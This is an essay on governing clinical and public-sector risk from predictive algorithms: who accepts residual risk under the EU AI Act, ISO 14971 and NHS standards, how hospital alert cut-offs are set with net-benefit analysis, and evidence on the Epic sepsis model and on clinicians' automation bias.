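The laboratory link costs one and a half times what it is worth, which few people would call grossly disproportionate, while the duplicate system costs two hundred times its worth. ALARP has no fixed multiple at which disproportion becomes gross, so somebody must decide the cases in between. Somebody must also choose the £200,000 value of a prevented harm, the only number in the table that an engineer can't improve by measurement. If the provider chose £50,000 instead, the link would cost six times its worth, and the provider would have a much better argument for leaving it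 out.

Some inexpensive precautions make the product worse. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite an example from ISO's guidance on an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with an electric current. Lowering its power below the effective level would reduce the risk of burns but defeat the device's purpose, so the current device rules do not require it. Similarly, a provider of the alert could switch it off for every patient with incomplete results. That would prevent some misleading scores, but those patients would lose whatever protection the alert gave them.

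### What the final text settled

The legislators moved Article 9 partway towards a standard of reasonableness. They replaced "as far as possible" with "in as far as technically feasible", limited the article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce, and required "appropriate and targeted" measures. The European Parliament had wanted the residual risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with experts and external stakeholders involved where relevant. The legislators left "reasonably" out of that sentence and mentioned the experts and stakeholders only in Recital 65. They did provide for guidance from regulators in Article 96, which instructs the Commission to write guidelines on applying these requirements.

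Taken literally, "technically feasible" would still require the £4 million duplicate, because engineers could build it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought the phrase could work only if lawyers read it together with the reasonableness language elsewhere in the article. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, goes further and treats Article 9(5) as an ALARP test. On his account, the provider must reduce the risk until any further step would be grossly disproportionate, and must be able to explain why the remaining risk is minor or outweighed by safeguards and benefits.

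This reading is sensible and a provider could apply it, but its legal basis is weaker. Article 9 contains neither the term ALARP nor the idea of gross disproportion, and Teichmann supports the reading largely by analogy with safety engineering. He also treats "as far as possible", which survives in Article 15, as equivalent to ALARP, although the device dispute of 2010 arose because the Commission insisted that the two differ. Scholars still disagree about whether a provider may weigh a system's benefits to society against its risks at all. Until the Commission's guidelines or a court settles the matter, a careful provider would install the laboratory link and record in writing why it refused the duplicate.

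Teichmann is more persuasive about harms to rights. The Act sets no figure for how much bias or loss of privacy is acceptable, but other law prohibits some outcomes. If an alert's errors unlawfully discriminated against a protected group, the provider could not defend them by showing that a correction was expensive. The provider can compare costs only among the lawful options, and even that is difficult. Schuett notes that nobody has settled how fair a system must be, or what to do when making it fairer reduces privacy.

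Teichmann also observes that the acceptable residual risk shrinks as methods improve. A provider that tolerated a bias because nobody knew how to remove it would have to reconsider that decision once a practical remedy existed. The record of a decision to accept risk should therefore include a review date and the events that would trigger an earlier review, along with the name of the person who made the decision.

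### Medical devices: management sets the policy

ISO 14971, last revised in 2019, is much clearer than the AI Act about who is responsible for what. The manufacturer's top management must first write a policy for setting criteria for acceptable risk. The policy must consider the law, relevant standards, the state of the art and known stakeholder concerns. It may adopt the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle or the benefit-risk rule of European device law, but the standard itself does not set an acceptable level of risk.

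For each device, a risk management plan then turns the policy into specific criteria and assigns responsibilities. The criteria also cover harms whose probability nobody can estimate. The team traces each hazard to a possible harm. With the deterioration alert, a late blood result could produce a reassuring score, which could lead a nurse to postpone a visit and miss the patient's deterioration. The team estimates the probability and severity of that harm and compares them with the criteria.

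If the risk is too high, the manufacturer first tries to make the design itself safer. If that isn't enough, it adds protective measures, such as an alarm, and turns to warnings and training only after that. It then evaluates the risk again. If the risk still fails the criteria and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may examine whether the medical benefits outweigh the risk. If they don't, the manufacturer has to modify the device or its intended use, or abandon the device.

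Risks that are acceptable individually can still add up to an unacceptable total, so the manufacturer also evaluates the overall residual risk. Before sale, it reviews whether the team carried out the plan and whether the overall risk is acceptable. After sale, it collects user reports and reopens the analysis if the estimates prove wrong.

Management sets the criteria before anyone knows whether the device will meet them, so a director who wants to launch a device that fails them has to change a written policy, which leaves a record. The weakness is that the same company writes the policy, makes the estimates and evaluates the result. In Europe, an outside certification body examines the risk file for many devices, but the standard doesn't include a number to compare it with.

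### The NHS: a second acceptance in the hospital

A manufacturer accepts risk for a typical hospital, but every hospital differs somewhat from the typical one. The NHS in England deals with this through two standards, which NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) describes. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy them. Both cover fixed-rule software as well as learned models.

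The manufacturer and the hospital deploying the product each have a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The manufacturer's officer oversees a hazard log, which lists every known hazard with its rating and controls, and a safety case report, which argues that the product is safe enough for its intended use. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, these documents must be good enough for the deploying organisation to make its own informed risk assessment. The hospital then adds what the manufacturer couldn't know, such as that one ward has two nurses at night or that the hospital laboratory closes at weekends.

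The guidance accompanying the standards rates each hazard on a grid of severity and likelihood. A risk with the highest rating is unacceptable. One with a middle rating is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical, and one with a lower rating is acceptable when the cost of further reduction outweighs the benefit. The grid comes close to ALARP, but a busy team can fill it in without discussing what preventing a harm is worth.

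The hospital's clinical safety officer reviews the evidence and approves the safety documents, while senior management provides the resources and is accountable for the deployment. This division is sound as long as nobody mistakes the officer's signature for the hospital's acceptance of the risk. The officer can confirm that the hazard log is complete and the risks were rated honestly, but only management can pay for another night nurse, so management should have to sign the decision to go without one. The officer also works for the hospital and may find it hard to withhold approval a week before launch.

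The two standards will probably soon carry more legal force. NHS England calls them mandatory on its consultation page, but its supporting information explains that health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" them, which means taking them seriously but being able to depart from them for good reason. Amendments that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow a stricter duty to comply and extend it to IT suppliers. The present versions of the standards date from 2018, and future versions are likely to use those powers.

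NHS England held eleven focus groups between January and July 2025. Participants wanted the requirements to stay compulsory, considered existing checks on compliance insufficient and identified AI governance as a gap. A public consultation followed and was due to close on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. Until a revision appears, hospitals that install learned models work under standards that NHS England considers inadequate for the risks of AI.

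### Public administration: Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019 and later amended, requires more senior approval for systems that could do more harm. It covers fixed rules as well as learned models, so it would apply to a Canadian federal version of the home-care points system even if the software only added up answers.

Before a system goes live, the department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system in one of four levels. The levels range from I, for slight, brief and reversible effects, to IV, for very serious and irreversible ones. From level II upwards the department needs peer review by qualified experts, with more of it at level IV. The deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers,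 must approve a level IV system. At levels III and IV, a human must also make the final decision in each case.

The principle is attractive, because a senior official has little reason to examine a system that books appointments, and a junior one shouldn't accept irreversible harm to thousands of people. But the department that wants the system also answers the questionnaire. If its answers about safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the impact score falls by 15%. This deduction moves a raw score of 55% from level III to level II, where the deputy head no longer has to approve the system. Departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders who read them may notice generous answers.

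In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum defines an AI use as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must follow minimum practices for these uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They had a year to comply and were then to stop any high-impact use that did not meet these requirements.

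An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a specific system. The officer must find in writing that the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. The officer must also track waivers and report them to the Office of Management and Budget.

The two grounds for a waiver differ. A finding that a safeguard does more harm than good is a comparison of risks that another expert can check. An agency may also be justified in skipping testing because a backlog of claims is growing, but the memorandum doesn't require the officer to show that the benefit of faster decisions exceeds the harm of untested ones. Chief AI officers are also responsible for promoting AI in their agencies, so the success of the people who can grant waivers depends partly on adoption. Canada sends the hardest decisions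 about accepting risk to ministers, while the United States keeps them inside the agency and relies on reporting. Neither arrangement requires approval from the people affected.

### Experts, accountable managers or the people affected

The case for experts is that they know how harm happens. A clinical safety officer will think of the ward with two nurses at night, and a statistician will notice that the tests included few patients on dialysis. But their training gives them no special authority over the £200,000. They also disagree among themselves, because an intensive care doctor sees the patients whom the alert missed and a ward nurse sees the false alarms. Experts have a stronger claim to delay a launch than to approve one, since a delay usually leaves existing care in place while someone else reviews the objection. (Delay has victims too if the system would have helped.)

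Managers and ministers are good candidates to accept the remaining risk because they can pay for a safer alternative, and a forum can demand an explanation if they don't. But managers may gain from a launch, as the Google case illustrates. Ministers are less likely to gain, and voters can remove them, but they have little time and depend on summaries written by their departments. A committee of ministers can examine only a handful of systems closely each year, so it suits only the most serious uses.

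The people affected bear the harm, and they often know things about it that the others don't, such as what a resident gives up when her home help falls by two hours a week. They are rarely a single group with one view. Patients whom an alert might save want it to be sensitive, patients whom it wakes at night may not, and future patients cannot attend the meeting. A patient panel with the final word would also be hard to hold to account, because its members answer to nobody for the result. They have most influence when they speak before management fixes the criteria, while it is still open which harms count and how heavily. (How to organise this is a separate problem.)

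The most defensible arrangement is for a named manager to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, or an elected body where the system allocates public benefits. That person or body should consult affected people while drafting the criteria and publish them before the test results are in. A clinician or caseworker with relevant knowledge should be able to send an objection to someone more senior. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, Schuett and Teichmann all work from legal texts, and none compares outcomes for patients or claimants under different decision-makers, so the case for this division rests on argument more than on measured results.

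### What standards bodies can settle

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. European standards organisations write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the EU cites them in its Official Journal. Committees of CEN and CENELEC, the main such organisations, could therefore influence acceptable risk more than any hospital or city does.

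Teichmann expects standards to reflect expert agreement on what is reasonably practicable, and suggests that a standard might set the acceptable rate of false positives for an AI system in cancer screening. That would spare patients from depending on whichever company supplied their hospital. But a false positive can mean an unnecessary biopsy, and lowering the rate usually means missing more cancers. Engineers and manufacturers have no obvious authority to make that trade-off for every woman in Europe.

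Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies have the legitimacy or expertise to decide what risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. Industry insiders dominate the committees, which have little experience of human rights. Civil society groups often cannot afford to attend, and restrictive membership rules often leave them without the standing to influence a vote. The Commission has asked the standards organisations to involve these groups and obtain expertise in fundamental rights. It can also write common specifications itself if a standard deals with those rights inadequately.

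Some limits do belong in standards. IEC 60601-1, the standard for medical electrical equipment, limits how much current may leak into a patient, and few people think this takes a decision away from politics. The limit has a basis in physiology, everyone wants to avoid the harm, and manufacturers can meet it without making the equipment less useful. None of these conditions holds for an acceptable rate of missed cancers or wrongly reduced benefits.

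Standards bodies can legitimately define terms, specify how to measure error rates in different groups of patients, list the hazards a provider must consider and require a signed record of who accepted the remaining risk. ISO 14971 already works largely this way. A standards committee could set out the options for the acceptable level of risk and their consequences, and leave the choice to a regulator, a hospital board or an elected council that must defend it in public.

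## Turning accepted risk into a cut-off

Once a hospital has accepted that its deterioration alert will miss some patients, the critical-care lead still has to set the cut-off. Every cut-off implies how many extra false alarms the hospital will accept to avoid missing one more patient, and the critical-care lead can calculate that number.

Three measures describe how an alert performs. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the alert flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, so a value of 25% means three false alarms for every true one. Calibration is how closely the model's scores match observed rates of deterioration, so if a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a score of 20% go on to deteriorate. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and usually lowers positive predictive value.

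Researchers often add a fourth figure, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. These measures can favour different models. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer, one of which ranked patients better (an AUC of 0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't choose between them on those facts alone, because neither AUC nor calibration accounts for how much a missed cancer or a needless biopsy harms the patient.

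### From harms to a threshold

Suppose a patient's risk of deteriorating is p. If the alert fires and the patient is deteriorating, earlier treatment brings a benefit, B. If the patient is fine, the alert does some harm, H, because a nurse leaves someone else's bedside or a doctor orders tests that nobody needed. On average, flagging this patient gains p × B and loses (1 − p) × H. The gain is larger when p/(1 − p) exceeds H/B. The threshold t is the risk at which the two are equal:

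t/(1 − t) = H/B

If finding one deteriorating patient is worth nine false alarms, H/B is 1/9 and the cut-off t is 10%. If it is worth four, t is 20%. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* applies the same calculation to cancer: if missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, a patient should have the procedure only when the risk is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. Anyone who sets a cut-off of 10% on a calibrated score has therefore decided, knowingly or not, that one missed patient is as bad as nine false alarms.

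The same ratio makes it possible to compare cut-offs. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the method in 2006, as *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* recounts, and it rests on a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here TP is the number of true alarms, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of patients. The formula subtracts the false alarms, weighted by the agreed exchange rate, from the true ones. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea to Charles Sanders Peirce, who gave each correct prediction a profit and each false one a loss. Usually nobody can measure either amount, but with a threshold people only have to agree on the ratio between them.

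### Two cut-offs for one hospital alert

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 500 deteriorate. Its critical-care lead is choosing between cut-offs of 10% and 20%.

| | 10% cut-off | 20% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients found | 400 | 300 |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 100 | 200 |
| False alarms | 1,300 | 700 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 30% |
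| Net benefit at t = 0.10 (nine false alarms per missed case) | 0.0256 | 0.0222 |
| Net benefit at t = 0.14 (six) | 0.0183 | 0.0183 |
| Net benefit at t = 0.20 (four) | 0.0075 | 0.0125 |

At t = 0.10, a false alarm counts a ninth as much as a true one. The lower cut-off therefore has a net benefit of 400/10,000 − (1,300/10,000) × 1/9, or 0.0256, which is equivalent to finding 256 patients with no false alarms. The higher cut-off is equivalent to finding 222. At t = 0.20, a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a true one, and the higher cut-off does better. At either threshold, both cut-offs beat having no alert, which has a net benefit of zero, and checking all 10,000 patients, which has a negative one.

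The two cut-offs differ only in how they treat the 700 patients who score between 10% and 20%. Of these, 100 deteriorate and 600 don't, so the cut-offs are equally good if missing one deteriorating patient is exactly as bad as six false alarms. The positive predictive value of 24% doesn't show this, because it averages these 700 patients with the higher-risk ones whom both cut-offs flag. The critical-care lead should ask the committee whether it would send a nurse to seven more patients to find one who is getting worse.

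An intensive care doctor would probably say yes, and so would a family that had lost someone the ward found too late. Ward nurses, who make the visits, have good reasons to say no. Epic made a version of this argument in 2021 after researchers criticised its sepsis model. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as saying that a low cut-off suits a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", while a higher one suits attending physicians and nurses.

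Epic's point is sound, although the company had an interest in blaming the cut-off. A false alarm does less harm when it adds a name to a list that a specialist team reviews twice a shift than when it interrupts a nurse who is giving medication. Two values of H give two thresholds, so the hospital could use 10% for the team's list and 20% for the nurse's phone.

The formula simplifies by assigning the same harm to every false alarm, although the fortieth in a night probably does more damage than the first, and the same benefit to finding each deteriorating patient. For these reasons, and because people rarely agree on one value of t, analysts usually plot net benefit over a range of values. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which deals with screening for opioid misuse, uses thresholds from 5% to 50%. If one cut-off has the highest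 net benefit at every value of t that any committee member would defend, the committee doesn't need to agree on t.

### When staffing sets the cut-off

Suppose instead that the wards can check only 1,000 alerts. The analyst raises the cut-off to 20%, where the number of alerts fits, and nobody discusses missed patients. The hospital now behaves as if finding one more patient were worth no more than six visits to patients who are fine, even if every committee member would have said nine. If finding a patient is worth nine visits, the table shows that the shortage reduces net benefit from 256 to 222, equivalent to finding about 33 fewer patients.

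Staffing belongs in the calculation, because a false alarm does more harm on a ward with two nurses than on one with six, but it is a mistake to treat the number of nurses as fixed. If a check takes fifteen minutes, the 700 extra checks take 175 hours, or nearly five weeks of work for one full-time nurse, and they find 100 more deteriorating patients. A board might well pay for that, or it might refuse if the same nurse would do more good elsewhere. Either way, the board would make the decision, instead of the analyst making it by adjusting a setting.

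Something similar can happen with the city's home-care assessment, which doesn't use probabilities. If the finance department moves the boundary of band six until the number of residents in it fits the budget, it has decided how many people with real needs will get too little help. The council can estimate that number by having assessors revisit a sample of residents just below the boundary.

### Whether the model's developers can leave values to others

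Philosophers of science debated this division of labour decades before hospitals had alerts. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He wanted far more certainty that a drug was free of a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles was free of defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

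Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. He added that one hypothesis may bear on many decisions, each with different consequences of error, so a single verdict could not suit them all. Most hospitals expect roughly this from a risk model. The developer supplies the 14%, and the critical-care lead decides whether it justifies a visit.

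Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that anyone who reports a probability of 14% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 14%. This objection isn't very strong against private degrees of belief, since a person can be 14% confident of something without accepting any further claim. It works better against software, because a company that sells a score has decided that the score's estimates are good enough to use for patients.

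Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) applies the argument to studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, in which pathologists disagreed about what the same slides of liver tissue showed. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes the study more likely to overstate the danger, and leaving them out makes it more likely to understate it. Either error has foreseeable consequences for people, so values bear on how to classify the slides, and that choice affects any probability the scientist later reports. Douglas argues that values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a result to be true is never a reason to believe it.

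If Douglas is right, a hospital that controls the cut-off controls only the last of several value judgements.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

American health systems used an algorithm that predicted health-care costs to choose patients for programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access that outsiders rarely get to the model's inputs, scores and target variable, and to the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

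The model was well calibrated for cost but not for illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The disparity in illness arose even though the developers had left race out of the inputs.

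Changing the cut-off would not have solved the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the group above the cut-off at every threshold over the 50th percentile. At the 97th percentile, the share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three models of their own in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

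Doctors' discretion hardly raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled. It was 19.2%, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and a gap that small could easily be chance.

A defender of Jeffrey could reply that the model predicted costs correctly, and that the error was to treat those costs as a measure of need. On this view, each hospital could have chosen for itself if the developer had supplied separate forecasts of cost, emergency visits and illness. Hospitals should ask vendors for such forecasts, but someone still has to decide which outcomes are worth forecasting, and the hospitals that bought this product received one number. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the developer's choice wasn't absurd, because the programmes aimed partly to save money. But how much saving money should count against treating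 illness is a question about values, and the developer had answered it before any hospital set a cut-off.

Using cost to measure need is a broader problem than the one in Douglas's slides, because cost is a different quantity from need, not a doubtful reading of it. The evaluations of Epic's sepsis model are closer to her example.

### What evaluations of the Epic sepsis model found

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied the first version of Epic's sepsis model to 38,455 past hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At a cut-off of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations, with about seven false alarms for each true one, and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

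The cases the model did find included 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time. The researchers took this number as a sign that the model added little to ordinary care. Epic, in the statement that Jercich reported, saw it as a success because staff might otherwise have missed these patients. If only those 183 patients count as a benefit, the hospital would have had to deal with 38 flagged hospitalisations for each one, and whether that is too many depends on t.

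The two sides also disagreed about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise. A later study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

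These results are now mostly out of date, because Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different type of model and that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the new version across 227,091 encounters at four health systems. It outperformed the first version at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, so the older findings remain relevant to their patients.

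The most useful result for anyone setting a cut-off is that the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases varied widely between hospitals: 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer than 60%, and probably far fewer. Even the 60% overstates the model's performance. The researchers left out the 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients who met the definition within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, when the model gives no reliable score. If those patients count as missed, a cut-off of 14 caught about 42%.

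The four systems were already using the alerts, which may prompt the cultures and antibiotics that researchers later treat as evidence of sepsis. This could make the model look better than it is. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by silently running a locally trained second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They got an AUC of 0.89, so the improvement seems to be real.

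They also found that the definition of sepsis matters as much as Singh's remark suggests. Of the same 198,494 encounters, 5,832 involved sepsis under the definition most researchers use, 3,881 under the one designed for public health surveillance and 2,366 under the one behind hospital quality reports. Every count of missed cases and false alarms therefore depends on the definition chosen. Patients who meet only some of the definitions are much like the borderline tissue in Douglas's liver slides.

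Dutta and colleagues also calculated net benefit. The model added value only at low thresholds, meaning only for people who think a false alarm does little harm. They warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A hospital that chooses t = 0.10 therefore has to use its own records to find which score corresponds to a 10% risk, rather than setting the cut-off at a score of 10.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the standard second version of Epic's sepsis model, without local training, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from the Tufts hospitals near Boston. They used the cut-off of 25 that Epic suggests for a first evaluation. Counting each hospital stay once, they found six false alerts for every true one. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and this usual method uses the highest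 score before sepsis, which can only be identified afterwards. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. A committee willing to accept ten false alerts per true one would approve the alert on the first count and reject it on the second.

| Evaluation | Version and setting | Cut-off | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
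|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | First version, Michigan | 6 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | Second version, four health systems | 14 to 37 | 60% (fixed for comparison) | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second version, Mass General Brigham | 9 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second version without local training, Tufts | 25 | 62% | 14.5% |

The evaluations used different definitions of sepsis and different patients, so the table can't be used to rank the hospitals. In every evaluation, most flagged patients did not have sepsis, so a better model has not removed the trade-off.

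A single cut-off can also miss a larger share of cases in some groups of patients than in others. At Tufts, a cut-off of 25 detected 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. The second figure is rough because the younger group had only 54 cases, but a gap in this direction would be expected if older patients generally score higher. Equal sensitivity would require a lower cut-off for younger patients, which would cause more false alarms among them.

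Muting, which silences a patient's alerts for a set time after the first one, also changes the effect of the cut-off. Wong and colleagues recommend it to reduce the number of alerts, and in their simulation an eight-hour mute reduced the total considerably. When Tuttle and colleagues tried the same interval, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They attribute this to early false alerts, which can silence a later alert just as the patient is becoming septic. One preprint from one hospital group doesn't settle this, but it's reason enough to test a muting rule on local data before relying on it.

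None of the 2026 studies measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis fell by 44% after an alert based on the Epic model was introduced, and they caution that it identified cases from billing codes and that staff may simply have been recognising milder ones. Epic's claim that the second version performs better therefore has good support, while its claim about better outcomes has much less. (Any benefit also depends on what clinicians do when an alert fires.)

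### What to record about a cut-off

The record should let someone who wasn't present reconstruct the choice. The invented hospital might write the following record after adding a response nurse so that staffing no longer forces the higher cut-off.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What the score predicts | Intensive care or death within a day; the vendor's definition, which the critical-care lead accepted |
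| Evidence | Version 3.2 of the software, run silently on 10,000 of the hospital's own patients |
| Options compared | 10%: 100 missed, 1,300 false alarms. 20%: 200 missed, 700 false alarms |
| Rate of exchange | Up to eight false alarms for one more patient found, so 10% is the better of the two |
| Staffing assumed | One response nurse on every shift; without that post, the wards can check only 1,000 alerts |
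| Delivery | Scores of 10% go to the response nurse, scores of 20% also to the ward nurse; no muting until tested |
| Differences between groups | Sensitivity and false alarms by age, sex, ethnicity and ward |
| Objections | Two ward managers preferred 20% throughout because of the load at night |
| Decision and review | Critical-care lead, with the date; review after six months, a software update or the loss of the nurse's post |

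A hospital that keeps the vendor's default setting should fill in the same entries, because it has chosen that cut-off as well.

The rate of exchange is the most important entry to require. If the vendor updates the model and the scores shift, an analyst can keep the eight-to-one ratio and calculate a new cut-off without reopening the debate. If someone later proposes 20%, the committee can ask whether the evidence has changed, whether the wards have lost staff, or whether the hospital now thinks a missed patient matters less than it did.

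## Choosing and preparing the clinicians who read outputs

When the deterioration alert flags a patient, the nurse or doctor who reads the flag determines what happens next. Hospital protocols usually call this work "clinical review", which covers three tasks: understanding the output, checking it against independent evidence, and deciding what to do. A clinician can do one of these well and another badly.

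### What clinical review involves

A nurse who takes a sepsis score of 60 to mean a 60% risk has misunderstood the output, even if she then examines the patient carefully. Checking an output requires evidence from outside the system, such as the dialysis catheter Adam Hart saw. Rereading the chart the model used is a weaker check, because a wrong blood result will distort both the model's output and the clinician's judgment. Melissa Beebe understood her patient's alert and had checked it, but only a physician could decide to disregard it.

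A click on "reviewed" doesn't show which of these tasks the clinician did. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and then reassessed them with AI output. Some residents changed a rating because the AI pointed to something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than their own judgement. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. These residents could truthfully have reported that they had reviewed the image and felt surer, even though they had found no new evidence in it.

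Some outputs are much easier to check than others. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of experiments on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that a radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis that a language model has argued for in fluent prose takes nearly as much reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that this difference may explain why AI has helped more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial in the review tested this hypothesis directly.

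### When clinicians see the output first

In the best-known experiment on wrong advice, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories. The suggestions supposedly came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that the least experienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment shows that experts are susceptible to bad advice, but it can't show how often bad advice misleads them in a clinic, where systems err less often and mistakes have consequences.

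Experience protected readers from AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. With so few readings in each group, this is weak evidence that senior staff are immune to being misled by AI.

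Findings that an AI misses may be harder for clinicians to guard against than its false ones, because a miss leaves no mark on the screen for them to question. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. They seem to have treated the absence of a mark as evidence that the image was normal.

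Developers often suggest explanations as a remedy. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with image-based explanations. Deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients over a certain age, lowered it by 11.3 points. With explanations, the biased models still lowered it by 9.1 points, and the improvement could easily be due to chance.

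*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises a later study of 35 neurosurgeons that found something similar with an ordinary model. AI predictions raised their accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, while highlighting the relevant regions added less than one percentage point. An explanation may help a clinician understand an output, but it comes from the same system, so it isn't independent evidence.

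Clinicians defer to people in this way too. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. The problem is already familiar in hospitals, where junior doctors sometimes agree with a consultant too quickly.

### When clinicians judge first

Asking clinicians to commit to a judgement before they see the output may make them defer to it less. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation first. But a randomised trial in 2026 didn't find that judging first produced better answers.

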